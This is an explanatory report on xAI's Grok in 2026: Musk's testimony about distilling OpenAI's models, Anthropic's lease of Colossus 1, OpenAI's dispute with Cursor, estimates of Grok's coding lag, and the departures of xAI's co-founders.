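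Distilling a model against its maker's terms is not necessarily a crime. Fortune wrote that Anthropic alleged violations of "corporate law", but in the statement Fortune quoted, Anthropic alleged violations of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. A company that discovers a breach of its terms can sue, but it is much faster to stop selling to the customer.

The terms are open to criticism too. AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of text without the authors' consent, so they are poorly placed to complain when others train on their models' output. A ban on building any "competing product" is also very broad when the seller's model can do part of almost any software company's work. But xAI is in no position to make these arguments, since its own terms are similar to OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

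### What Musk conceded under oath

Musk testified about distillation on 30 April 2026, in a California federal court, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* reports the exchange. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether he knew what distillation was, and Musk said it meant using one AI model to train another. Savitt asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI, and Musk answered that generally all the AI companies did. When Savitt asked if that was a yes, Musk said "Partly."

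Savitt then asked whether OpenAI's technology had played any part in developing xAI. Musk replied, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

Musk therefore conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. In this exchange he didn't say which versions of Grok were involved, how much of the training data came from OpenAI, or whether any of it was code, and he didn't mention Claude.

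His second answer describes a milder practice, validating a model, which means checking it, for example by having a rival's model grade its answers. This doesn't have to put any of the rival's text into the training data, although the grades can shape the model if its makers train it to earn higher ones.

In its August statement, OpenAI wrote that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI "had violated OpenAI's terms of service". In the exchange that WIRED published, he admitted the conduct but not that it violated the terms. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable if the terms forbid training rival models on its outputs, but Musk's defence was that everybody does it.

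He may be right. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that people in the industry had widely assumed American AI companies distilled each other's models to avoid falling behind, and it calls xAI's the first confirmed case. If the practice is common, the testimony is weaker evidence that Grok in particular lagged, because a company might train on a rival's outputs even if its own model were nearly as good.

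Musk's testimony makes the June report about Claude easier to believe, because a company that had trained on one rival's outputs probably wouldn't have had strong scruples about training on another's. Musk made the admission under oath and had nothing to gain from it.

### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

In early May, about a week after Musk's testimony, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre. The deal gave it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The same day, Anthropic drew on this and other deals to double Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for paying customers.

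Anthropic badly needed the computers. Its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it had been rationing access, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. He was presumably describing an annual rate, because the run rate had only slightly more than tripled since December.

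Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. After the deal, he wrote on X that he had spent time with its team and "no one set off my evil detector". He added that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. He also had a strong commercial reason, because the AI segment had lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

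SpaceX's share prospectus of 20 May, quoted in Willison (2026), sets Anthropic's fee at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower rate only in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. That is consistent with the prospectus, since the 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029 come to $43.75 billion, before adding the two months at the lower rate.

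Two details make the headline figure less impressive. Because of the 90-day exit, Anthropic is firmly committed at any time to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. The price also covers capacity at both Colossus sites, according to the prospectus, not just Colossus 1.

Some people concluded from the lease that xAI was giving up on Grok. Willison at first called this a misconception, because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for itself. In June he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too, and that Google had also bought capacity from xAI. According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. But it was now renting computers to two companies whose models competed with Grok, which it would be less likely to do if it urgently needed every chip.

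The lease also gave SpaceX leverage over Anthropic. In January, Anthropic could cut off xAI's engineers with few consequences for itself. From May, SpaceX could respond to a similar move by ending the lease, and Anthropic would have three months to find the capacity elsewhere.

### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, developers could keep using the OpenAI models already in Cursor, but Cursor wouldn't get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

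OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience of "Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and cited xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Musk had conceded in April. OpenAI also argued that as its models became more capable, it had a greater duty to make sure customers followed its terms.

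The contract helps explain the timing, because it gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed hands. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to cancel on those grounds, so giving notice was sensible even if it hoped for a settlement.

Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less." Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that he called OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy" and repeated his claim that they had stolen a nonprofit. A jury had ruled against him on that claim earlier in the year because he had sued too late.

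Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more diplomatic. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, he said that talks with OpenAI were under way, and that for years Cursor had regarded its platform as neutral infrastructure. He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Gear Live, 2026).

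That figure is hard to interpret. It could mean that one customer in twenty used nothing but OpenAI's models, or that every customer used them for one request in twenty, in which case everyone would notice the loss. It also covers only the models Cursor already had, and OpenAI was withholding a new one that developers might have liked better. Truell also had good reason to make the loss sound small.

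Claude shared the remaining 95% of the traffic with models from Google, xAI and Cursor itself, and Truell's figure doesn't show each company's share.

Developers could still get around the shutoff by entering their own OpenAI access keys in Cursor and paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to, noting that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan.

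### Why Anthropic stayed

A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, an editor that SpaceX owned. By contrast, Anthropic had previously cut off Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI.

Cursor's customers are mostly ordinary software developers, not engineers building a rival to Claude, so supplying Cursor doesn't quite reverse the January decision. But in the similar case of Windsurf, Anthropic cut back the company's access to Claude before a rival had completed its purchase of Windsurf.

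One explanation for OpenAI's withdrawal is competition between coding tools. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that OpenAI was strengthening Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for its models. It also thought the withdrawal would give SpaceX more reason to build Cursor around Grok. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic made the opposite choice even though its Claude Code competes with Cursor just as directly.

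The most obvious difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is that Anthropic was leasing scarce computing capacity from SpaceX. Cursor also brought Anthropic business from developers who didn't use Claude Code. OpenAI had spent the year fighting Musk in court and had heard him concede that xAI trained on OpenAI's models. Anthropic had a similar grievance, if Kay's sources were right, but it had much more to lose from a quarrel.

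### The November deadline

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off Cursor, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold, according to Constantin.

OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams had made the agreement possible. This fits its original explanation, because a supplier worried about distillation would want tighter control over its outputs. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken Cursor, it would have had little reason to come back with its best models. It may also have used the notice to bargain for better terms, which would fit the same facts. OpenAI described the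 protections only in general terms, so it's unclear whether they would stop xAI from training Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

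## How far behind was Grok in the spring of 2026, and what did Musk admit?

In the spring of 2026 Grok was probably about half a year behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it may have been further behind in coding. Musk admitted the coding lag several times but never said how large it was. He also kept predicting that xAI would catch up within months, but it missed his deadlines for coding. xAI had no coding agent of its own until 14 May, and few companies or government agencies were using Grok. All the figures below describe versions of Grok that xAI has since replaced.

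### Musk's statements from January to May

In December 2025, Musk praised Claude Opus 4.5 but claimed that Grok was better at logic. In January 2026, he conceded that the upcoming version of Grok would not match Opus 4.5 at programming. This was his most specific admission, since he named both a rival model and a skill.

On 11 February Musk told xAI's staff that he was reorganising the company into four areas: coding, the chatbot and voice product, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a software company to be run by AI agents. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A faster company that starts behind will lead only after it has caught up.

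Also in February, Musk forecast in a reply to a user on X that Grok Code, xAI's coding product, would be "close to Claude by April, roughly equal by May" and potentially ahead by June, as Mordi reported. The June date depended on the Colossus 2 data centre reaching full capacity. He also compared future coding models to a self-driving car that drives perfectly. If the best models do come close to making no mistakes, the leaders will have little room left to improve, and a company that is behind can catch up by reaching the same level.

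On Wednesday 11 March, Musk arrived late to speak at a conference and explained that he had been in a "giant sort of all-hands on coding". He said xAI was "currently behind on coding" but that he expected it to "catch up and exceed our competitors" by the middle of the year, according to The Information. His forecast had slipped slightly since February, when he expected Grok to be roughly equal to Claude by May, although he now sounded surer that xAI would pull ahead.

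The next day Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". This became his most quoted statement about the company.

On 14 March Musk replied to Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who had estimated that xAI trailed the leading companies by about seven months. Musk said xAI would "catch up this year". He added that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026). His deadline for catching up was later than the one he had given three days before, but it covered AI in general, not just coding.

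Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported that xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, told staff in an April memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors. Nicolls was a SpaceX executive who had run engineering for the Starlink satellite service. On 17 April Musk wrote that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do". Basenor's *Elon Musk* described the remark as an attempt to lower expectations.

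By mid-May Nicolls, the company's president, had also urged staff to match Claude's performance across tasks, which he called a "near-term goal", according to The Star's *Musk’s xAI unveils first coding agent in bid to rival Anthropic* (2026). Musk had expected Grok to be roughly equal to Claude in May, but Nicolls's goal implies that it had not yet caught up.

On 26 May a critic on X compared Grok unfavourably with ChatGPT and Claude. Musk replied, "What you say is true, but nonetheless our AI will be great." The American Bazaar's *Musk defends Grok as SpaceXAI eyes massive IPO* (2026) quotes him as adding that whether it would be the best "remains to be seen". He asked people to look again in three years, although in February he had hoped to be ahead by June.

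In his defence, Musk said xAI was only three years old, half the age of Anthropic and a quarter the age of OpenAI. He was exaggerating slightly, since Anthropic was about five and OpenAI ten. He also recalled that SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it succeeded. xAI's youth is a fair excuse for the lag, but not for his forecasts, because he knew the company's age when he made them.

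### What he conceded, and what others read into it

Musk conceded that Grok was behind in coding, that xAI had been set up badly, and that an unfavourable comparison with ChatGPT and Claude was true. These admissions are credible because they went against his interests. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI was a large part of what it was offering investors.

Musk's forecasts deserve less trust than his admissions, because promising a quick recovery made the admissions much less damaging. Investors who might sell on hearing that a product is behind may buy instead if they also hear that it will be ahead by the summer.

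Nicolls's remarks are also good evidence, because he was writing to staff who knew the state of the models. He had just taken over, though, and a new boss gains from describing a bad starting point. His memo also covered the whole company, including its computers, whose training performance he called "embarrassingly low". The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but a "model flops utilization" of about 11%, meaning that only about 11% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed went into useful calculation for the model. If all the chips had been training models, they would have done the work of about 55,000 perfectly used ones. No company comes near 100%, but doubling xAI's utilization would have added as much computing as buying another 500,000 chips.

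Others read more into Musk's post of 12 March than into his other statements. He mentioned neither Grok nor coding in its famous passage. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked the post to the departures of senior staff, including a co-founder who left that day. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, linked it to coding because the Financial Times had reported that Musk was dismissing staff out of frustration with the coding product.

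Electrek (2026) drew the harshest conclusion, writing that xAI, "presented to investors as a frontier AI lab worth $250 billion", now had to be rebuilt from scratch. SpaceX had bought xAI at that valuation on 2 February, 38 days before the post. Musk was on both sides of the deal, and if he already believed then that xAI was badly built, he had a duty to take that into account in the price.

But even if xAI was badly organised, it had one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. Musk may also have been talking mainly about xAI's staff and how it had hired them. Around the same time, he wrote that xAI had turned down many talented applicants over the years, some without an interview, and that he was going back through the old applications. That fits a complaint about hiring better than an admission that Grok had to be started again. Both readings are consistent with a lag in coding,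 which he had admitted separately the day before.

Some reports were also more specific than Musk. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* described him as admitting that Grok trailed "competitors like Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI" in coding, but in the remarks quoted from the conference he spoke only of "our competitors". The difference matters most for Google, which was itself struggling to keep up with Anthropic. xAI would be in a much better position if it trailed only the leader in coding than if it also trailed the companies trying to catch up.

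The claim that Grok was far behind came from xAI's employees, not from Musk. Tangermann cites a Financial Times report that staff worried poor training data had left Grok well behind Claude Code and Codex. They were in a good position to judge, but "far behind" doesn't specify the size of the gap.

### Was it really seven months?

The ideal test of the coding gap would run Grok and Claude in the same harness on the same long programming jobs and count how many each finished. The best-known public comparisons from that spring measured broader abilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how the two compared at coding.

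Wildeford's estimate is the most useful because it is expressed in time. He drew on benchmarks and news reports to rank the AI developers by how many months they were behind the leaders:

- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were virtually tied for first place.
- xAI and Meta were about seven months behind.
- Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were about nine months behind.
- Mistral, a French company, was about a year and a half behind.

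By this estimate, xAI was much closer to the Chinese companies than to the leaders, even though it had one of the largest stocks of chips. The estimated seven-month lag implies that Grok in mid-March 2026 was about as good as the best models of August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.

Coding tools improved a lot in those months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) described Claude Code with that model as a "step change in performance". A programmer using a model from before November would have noticed a much bigger difference than a seven-month gap might suggest, which may be partly why complaints about Grok centred on coding.

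Musk's January admission gives a rough check on Wildeford's number. If the coming Grok he meant was Grok 4.20, which was available in February, then it fell short of a Claude model that was already about three months old. That would put Grok at least three months behind in coding, and possibly much more, since Musk didn't say how far short it would fall.

On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another model built for coding. Within weeks of Musk's statement, matching Opus 4.5 no longer meant matching the best Claude. Interconnects wrote of "fine margins" between the two new models, so by then Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the lead in coding.

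#### How fast xAI would have had to move

A lag in months makes it possible to work out how ambitious Musk's forecasts were. Suppose the leaders make one month of progress each month. A company that is *L* months behind and wants to draw level in *T* months has to make *L* + *T* months of progress in that time. It therefore has to move 1 + *L*/*T* times as fast as the leaders. If Wildeford's seven months also held for coding, Musk's forecasts come out like this:

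| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Time allowed | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Roughly equal to Claude in coding by May | about 3 months | 3.3 times the leaders' |
| 11 March | Ahead of competitors in coding by mid-year | 3.7 months | more than 2.9 times |
| 14 March | Level with the leaders in AI generally by the end of the year | 9.6 months | 1.7 times |

The third forecast is far less extreme than the other two, although it came only three days after the second.

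A follower can move faster than the leaders for a while because it can copy methods that others have shown to work, hire people who know them, or train on a rival's outputs, as xAI reportedly did with Claude's. xAI also had a great deal of unused computing performance to recover. And models improve in jumps, so a company can look seven months behind one day and release a much better model the next. Moving three times as fast as the leaders for a few months isn't impossible, but it would be remarkable for a company in the middle of replacing its management.

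The forecasts for coding failed by xAI's own account. In April, when Grok was supposed to be close to Claude, Nicolls wrote that the company was clearly behind. In May, when Grok and Claude were supposed to be roughly equal, matching Claude was still a goal. Grok 4.5 arrived on 8 July, just after the mid-year deadline, and Musk said Anthropic's Fable was better. The general forecast was much more accurate. By mid-August, Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a broad index of model ability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

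#### Puzzles and popularity

Electrek's article pointed to another measure, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, that every blue square drops until it hits something. The puzzles need no knowledge of programming, and their designers tried to make them hard to solve from memory.

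Electrek wrote that in March xAI was well behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on ARC-AGI, both in its score and in what it cost to get that score. This doesn't show that Grok was bad at coding. But it counts against Musk's December claim that Grok beat Opus 4.5 at logic that wasn't in Opus's pre-training, because ARC-AGI tests something close to that. Musk later promoted Grok for its low price, but in March the older versions weren't cheaper than their rivals, at least on these puzzles.

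A ranking based on users' votes makes the gap look much smaller. On the website Arena, people enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) reproduces the ranking as of 8 April. Grok 4.1 was twentieth, one place behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four behind GPT-5.4. It ranked above some older Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27th place and Claude Opus 4.1 in 34th.

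Grok 4.1's twentieth place makes it look further behind than it was, because the list counts each version of a model separately, and several entries are the same model with different settings. Grok 4.1 also wasn't xAI's newest model by then, so a newer version might have ranked higher.

A difference of one place in the ranking can also mean almost nothing. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, A should win a share of the votes between them equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 20-point lead, A should win about 53% of the votes.

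Arena's voters would have had trouble telling Grok 4.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but engineers at Musk's own companies could reportedly tell Grok from Claude easily, probably because the two groups wanted different things from the models. Most Arena votes are about a single answer to a fairly short question, and people may prefer an answer for its style. Over a coding agent's long jobs, differences in reliability too small for a voter to notice add up.

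Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of Grok's general lag in March, though it is one forecaster's judgement. The coding lag was probably at least as long, because Musk, his staff and his engineers all identified coding as the weakness, but nobody outside xAI could have measured it exactly.

### A year without a coding agent

xAI was also late with the tool around the model. It launched Grok Build, the terminal version, on 14 May 2026, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) called it the company's first coding agent. Anthropic had made Claude Code generally available on 22 May 2025, so xAI was eight days short of a year behind. Even then Grok Build was only an early test version.

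That makes xAI's earlier sales effort look premature. Bloomberg reported in April that the company had spent months trying to persuade businesses to code with Grok. At the time, it was offering them a model and a chatbot, while Anthropic had a finished coding agent.

*Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok Build did most of what developers had come to expect from a coding agent. A developer started it in a project folder and described a task, such as limiting how often customers could send requests to a service. The agent could first write a plan for the developer to comment on or change. After editing the files, it showed the old and new lines so the developer could decide which changes to keep. It could also run without its screen interface, so other programs could run it automatically.

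Grok Build could read instruction files written for Claude Code, which suggests that xAI saw Claude Code users as potential customers. Developers often keep these files to give their coding agent standing instructions, such as which tests to run or how to name things. A team could therefore try Grok Build without rewriting its instructions. This was sensible for a latecomer because it made switching a little easier.

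The price was a much bigger obstacle. At launch, Grok Build was available only to subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, which cost $300 a month, so few programmers could form an opinion of Grok as a coding agent before the summer. OpenAI's Codex already had 4 million weekly users. Limiting an early version to a small group is normal because it keeps the number of complaints manageable, and xAI included a way for users to report bugs.

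The launch of Grok Build closed only part of the gap. Nicolls wanted Grok to match Claude's performance across tasks, and Grok Build could help only to the extent that the tool had caused the gap.

From 14 May, xAI's engineers also had their own alternative to Claude Code, so if they preferred Claude after that date, that would be stronger evidence against Grok itself.

### Three uses out of 400

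Grok was also failing to win customers outside Musk's companies. In a report carried by The Standard, Reuters reviewed the US government's inventory of its AI use for 2025 and found more than 400 publicly identified uses that named a supplier. Only three, less than 1%, involved Grok or xAI. OpenAI's models, including those in Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234, while Google's parent Alphabet had 33 and Anthropic had 26.

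Price can't explain this. Agencies could get Grok for 42 cents each through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Competitors offered similar prices, hoping agencies would get used to their products and pay more later. Grok also had influential supporters. The Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk had led, urged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok even though Homeland Security hadn't approved it.

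However, many agencies left the supplier's name blank in the inventory, and they disagreed about what counted as a use. The inventory also excludes the Pentagon and usually omits national security work. Grok's deal with the General Services Administration dates from September 2025, so agencies had only a few months to adopt it under that deal before the year ended.

The count of three may also be slightly too low. Reuters describes three entries for Grok among the government's more ambitious projects, all limited tests, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. But it also mentions two other agencies where staff used Grok for simple jobs, such as drafting documents and social media posts. Even if the true number were six, Grok's share would still be under 2%.

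Reuters found other signs of weak demand. xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok hadn't met the department's requirements, according to one person familiar with the matter. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a security approval required for sensitive government work, but three of the department's IT staff said they weren't aware of anyone there using Grok.

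Grok also saw little use at businesses. Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers' employees use the web, told Reuters that 2 in every 1,000 users were using Grok, down from a peak of 5. Grok users spent less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT users spent with ChatGPT.

#### Why adoption is a poor measure of ability

The government's figures don't establish that Grok was a very bad model, because the inventory doesn't seem to measure coding ability. If it did, Anthropic should have been near the top, since some of Google's own engineers preferred to code with Claude at the time. Instead, Anthropic had fewer uses than Google and about a ninth as many as OpenAI.

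Much of OpenAI's lead comes from Microsoft Copilot, which many officials already had. The Office of Personnel Management said Copilot was its most commonly used AI tool, and agencies that run on Microsoft's software can adopt it easily. Politics also affects which tools agencies use. The Trump administration has since blacklisted Claude, which could reduce Anthropic's 26 uses to zero even if Claude remains as capable as before.

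Security approval is another requirement, and it has little to do with how well a model writes code. Vineet Jain, whose company Egnyte sells AI software to businesses, told Reuters that Grok's low federal use suggested it lacked the necessary "security rigor". He called the low use a "canary in the coal mine" for SpaceX's hopes of selling AI to large organisations. He may be right about the sales, but an agency can reject an excellent model because its maker hasn't finished the approval paperwork.

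Adoption figures can also make a small difference in quality look enormous. If every agency tested five models and picked the best, a model that always came a close second would have no users. So Grok's three uses against OpenAI's 234 don't measure how much better OpenAI's models were.

Hardly any of the reported federal use of Grok was programming, so it is weak evidence of how well Grok could code. The most relevant comment in Reuters' report came from the Pentagon source who had described DARPA's preference for Claude in coding. He said that the agency's more sophisticated engineers used Claude or Gemini partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". This is a judgement about ability, and unlike the inventory, it comes from someone who had seen engineers choose between the models. But it is one person's opinion, and it doesn't show whether Grok was three months behind or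 a year.

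## Why did Grok fall behind, and what part did departures and layoffs play?

Grok was already behind in coding before most of xAI's senior people left. In January 2026, Musk conceded that the next Grok would not match Claude at programming. Eight of xAI's eleven co-founders left in the first three months of the year, and by May the company had also lost more than 50 other researchers and engineers. The departures in February and March came too late to cause the lag, but they probably slowed Grok's recovery. xAI had plenty of chips, but weak training data and a late start on a coding product better explain the lag. Bad management may have contributed to both the lag and the departures.

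### The eleven co-founders

Counts of xAI's founders differ because some journalists include Musk. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 11 February that six of the original twelve had left. By mid-March nine of the eleven besides Musk had left, and by the end of the month all eleven had, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

| Co-founder | Left | Reported role or reason |
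|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | mid-2024 | Infrastructure; went back to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Former Google engineer |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer; started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety; reported tensions over model performance |
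| Toby Pohlen | by mid-March 2026 | Ran Macrohard for 16 days |
| Zihang Dai | week of 9 March 2026 | Senior technical staff |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Reportedly blamed for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pre-training |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Described as Musk's "right-hand operator" |

Only three founders left xAI in its first 33 months. Kosic left first, about a month before xAI announced a funding round that valued it at $24 billion (Fortune, 2024). Investors had seen his name on a slide about the founding team.

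The last two exits are less well documented than most of the others. The Next Web wrote that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and called the founders' complete departure "reported". The Information later stated as fact that every co-founder except Musk had gone.

Reports differ on Zhang's job. *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, an account of a Financial Times report in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, describes him as head of pre-training, while Bloomberg said he had overseen image generation. He may have held both jobs, or moved from one to the other. Neither job obviously covers coding, yet Musk reportedly held him responsible for a coding product, so it seems to have been unclear who was in charge of coding at xAI.

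### Resignations, dismissals and layoffs

What we can infer from a departure from xAI depends on why the person left, but news stories often group all the departures into one "exodus". A researcher may have taken a better offer from Meta or been fired for poor work, and a layoff may reflect only a decision to drop a project.

The best-known dismissals came in March, when Musk sent "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI and they let several employees go, according to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the managers examined individual employees' work and dismissed some whose performance they judged inadequate. Both outlets were relaying the Financial Times, so they count as one source, and neither gives a more exact number than "several".

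Zhang's exit is harder to classify. Reuters wrote that Musk had pushed out more co-founders, while Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that Zhang told colleagues he was resigning after Musk blamed him and took away his duties. Both accounts can be true, since a manager who loses his duties hasn't been fired but has little reason to stay. Bloomberg reported more neutrally that Zhang and Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, each announced that they had left.

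The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and left since SpaceX bought xAI in February, citing several people with knowledge of the moves. The total combines "layoffs, firings and voluntary departures" without a number for each, so it doesn't show how many of them the company wanted to keep. The headline names Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI startup, as having hired xAI staff, which suggests that the company wanted to keep at least some of those who left. The significance of the total also depends on the size of the workforce, since 50 people would be a quarter of a team of 200 but a twentieth of a team of 1,000.

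More cuts came in May. Within weeks of SpaceX getting its option to buy Cursor, Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices to discuss its staff's work. Further exits followed, including staff cuts on a Friday, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. Cursor's employees may have given opinions on who should go, but they had no formal authority over xAI's staff because SpaceX had only an option on their company at the time. SpaceX and Tesla managers had also been removing people since March and might have made the same cuts without the visits.

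A later round of layoffs had little to do with coding. Over about a week in November, the company laid off around 60 people, most of the team working on its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Musk told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later stages, and presented the founders' exits as part of a planned reorganisation, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote. There is some truth in this, but it fits badly with what happened next. Pohlen left Macrohard sixteen days after taking it over, which is hard to square with a planned reorganisation. Recruiters were also going back to candidates xAI had rejected, often with better pay than before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. If xAI had meant to lose these people, it would presumably have lined up their replacements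 first.

### The new managers

The people who took over came from Cursor and SpaceX. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg came from Cursor, before SpaceX had an option to buy that company, and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder. They knew how to build a coding tool. The others, including xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, came from SpaceX, mostly from Starlink.

In June, xAI also put a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, in charge of the team that supplies Grok with human-made training material. The team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science. Garabedian, who had been at SpaceX since 2021, replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half, according to an internal note described in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

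These appointments are a clue to what Musk thought was wrong. Starlink's engineers have experience running large technical systems reliably, which is useful if chips are sitting idle or a big team is badly organised. That experience is less obviously useful for choosing examples that teach a model to fix bugs. Garabedian might still improve matters, because managing hundreds of experts is partly a problem of logistics and quality control. But xAI would have depended more on the people from Cursor for judgement about programming data.

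### Were chips the constraint?

xAI had around 500,000 chips, so a shortage of hardware does not explain the lag. But it was getting only about 11% of the chips' theoretical maximum into useful work. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most competitors found it hard to get past 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low".

A rival that reached 40% could do the same amount of useful work with about 137,500 chips (500,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40), so xAI may have had no more training capacity than a competitor with little more than a quarter as many chips. The comparison is rough because the chips are not all the same model and the 11% covers only a few weeks. Chips also sit idle between training runs while researchers study the results and decide what to try next, but this happens at every company, so it doesn't explain why xAI did so much worse.

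The lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is strong evidence that xAI was not short of computing, even if only useful computing counts. xAI leased out more than 220,000 chips, leaving about 280,000 if the two counts are comparable. It could make up for the loss by raising its utilisation from 11% to just under 20%, which is still half the level its rivals found difficult to reach. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records that Musk also compared the lease to SpaceX's launching of competitors' satellites, a kind of business that a company can run only if it has spare capacity.

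Chips may have become a constraint later, because Musk chose to ration them. By November Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute, up from $1.25 billion in the original agreement, and Google was paying about $800 million, according to the New York Times report that Ehsan summarised. Musk told staff that revenue per chip was all that mattered for competitiveness, and asked engineers to justify their use of expensive chips. In August he had renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

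Under those rules, a researcher will hesitate to run an experiment that will probably fail, even if success would be very valuable. The rationing might therefore hold Grok back in 2027, but it can't have caused the lag in the spring, when the chips were underused.

### Poor data from programmers

Musk's own auditors concentrated on the quality of the training data and identified it as one of the causes of the delay in coding, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Their finding is unusually relevant because they could look at the data, whereas most outside critics were guessing from Grok's answers. But they were newcomers from a rocket company and a car company, so they may not have been the best judges of it.

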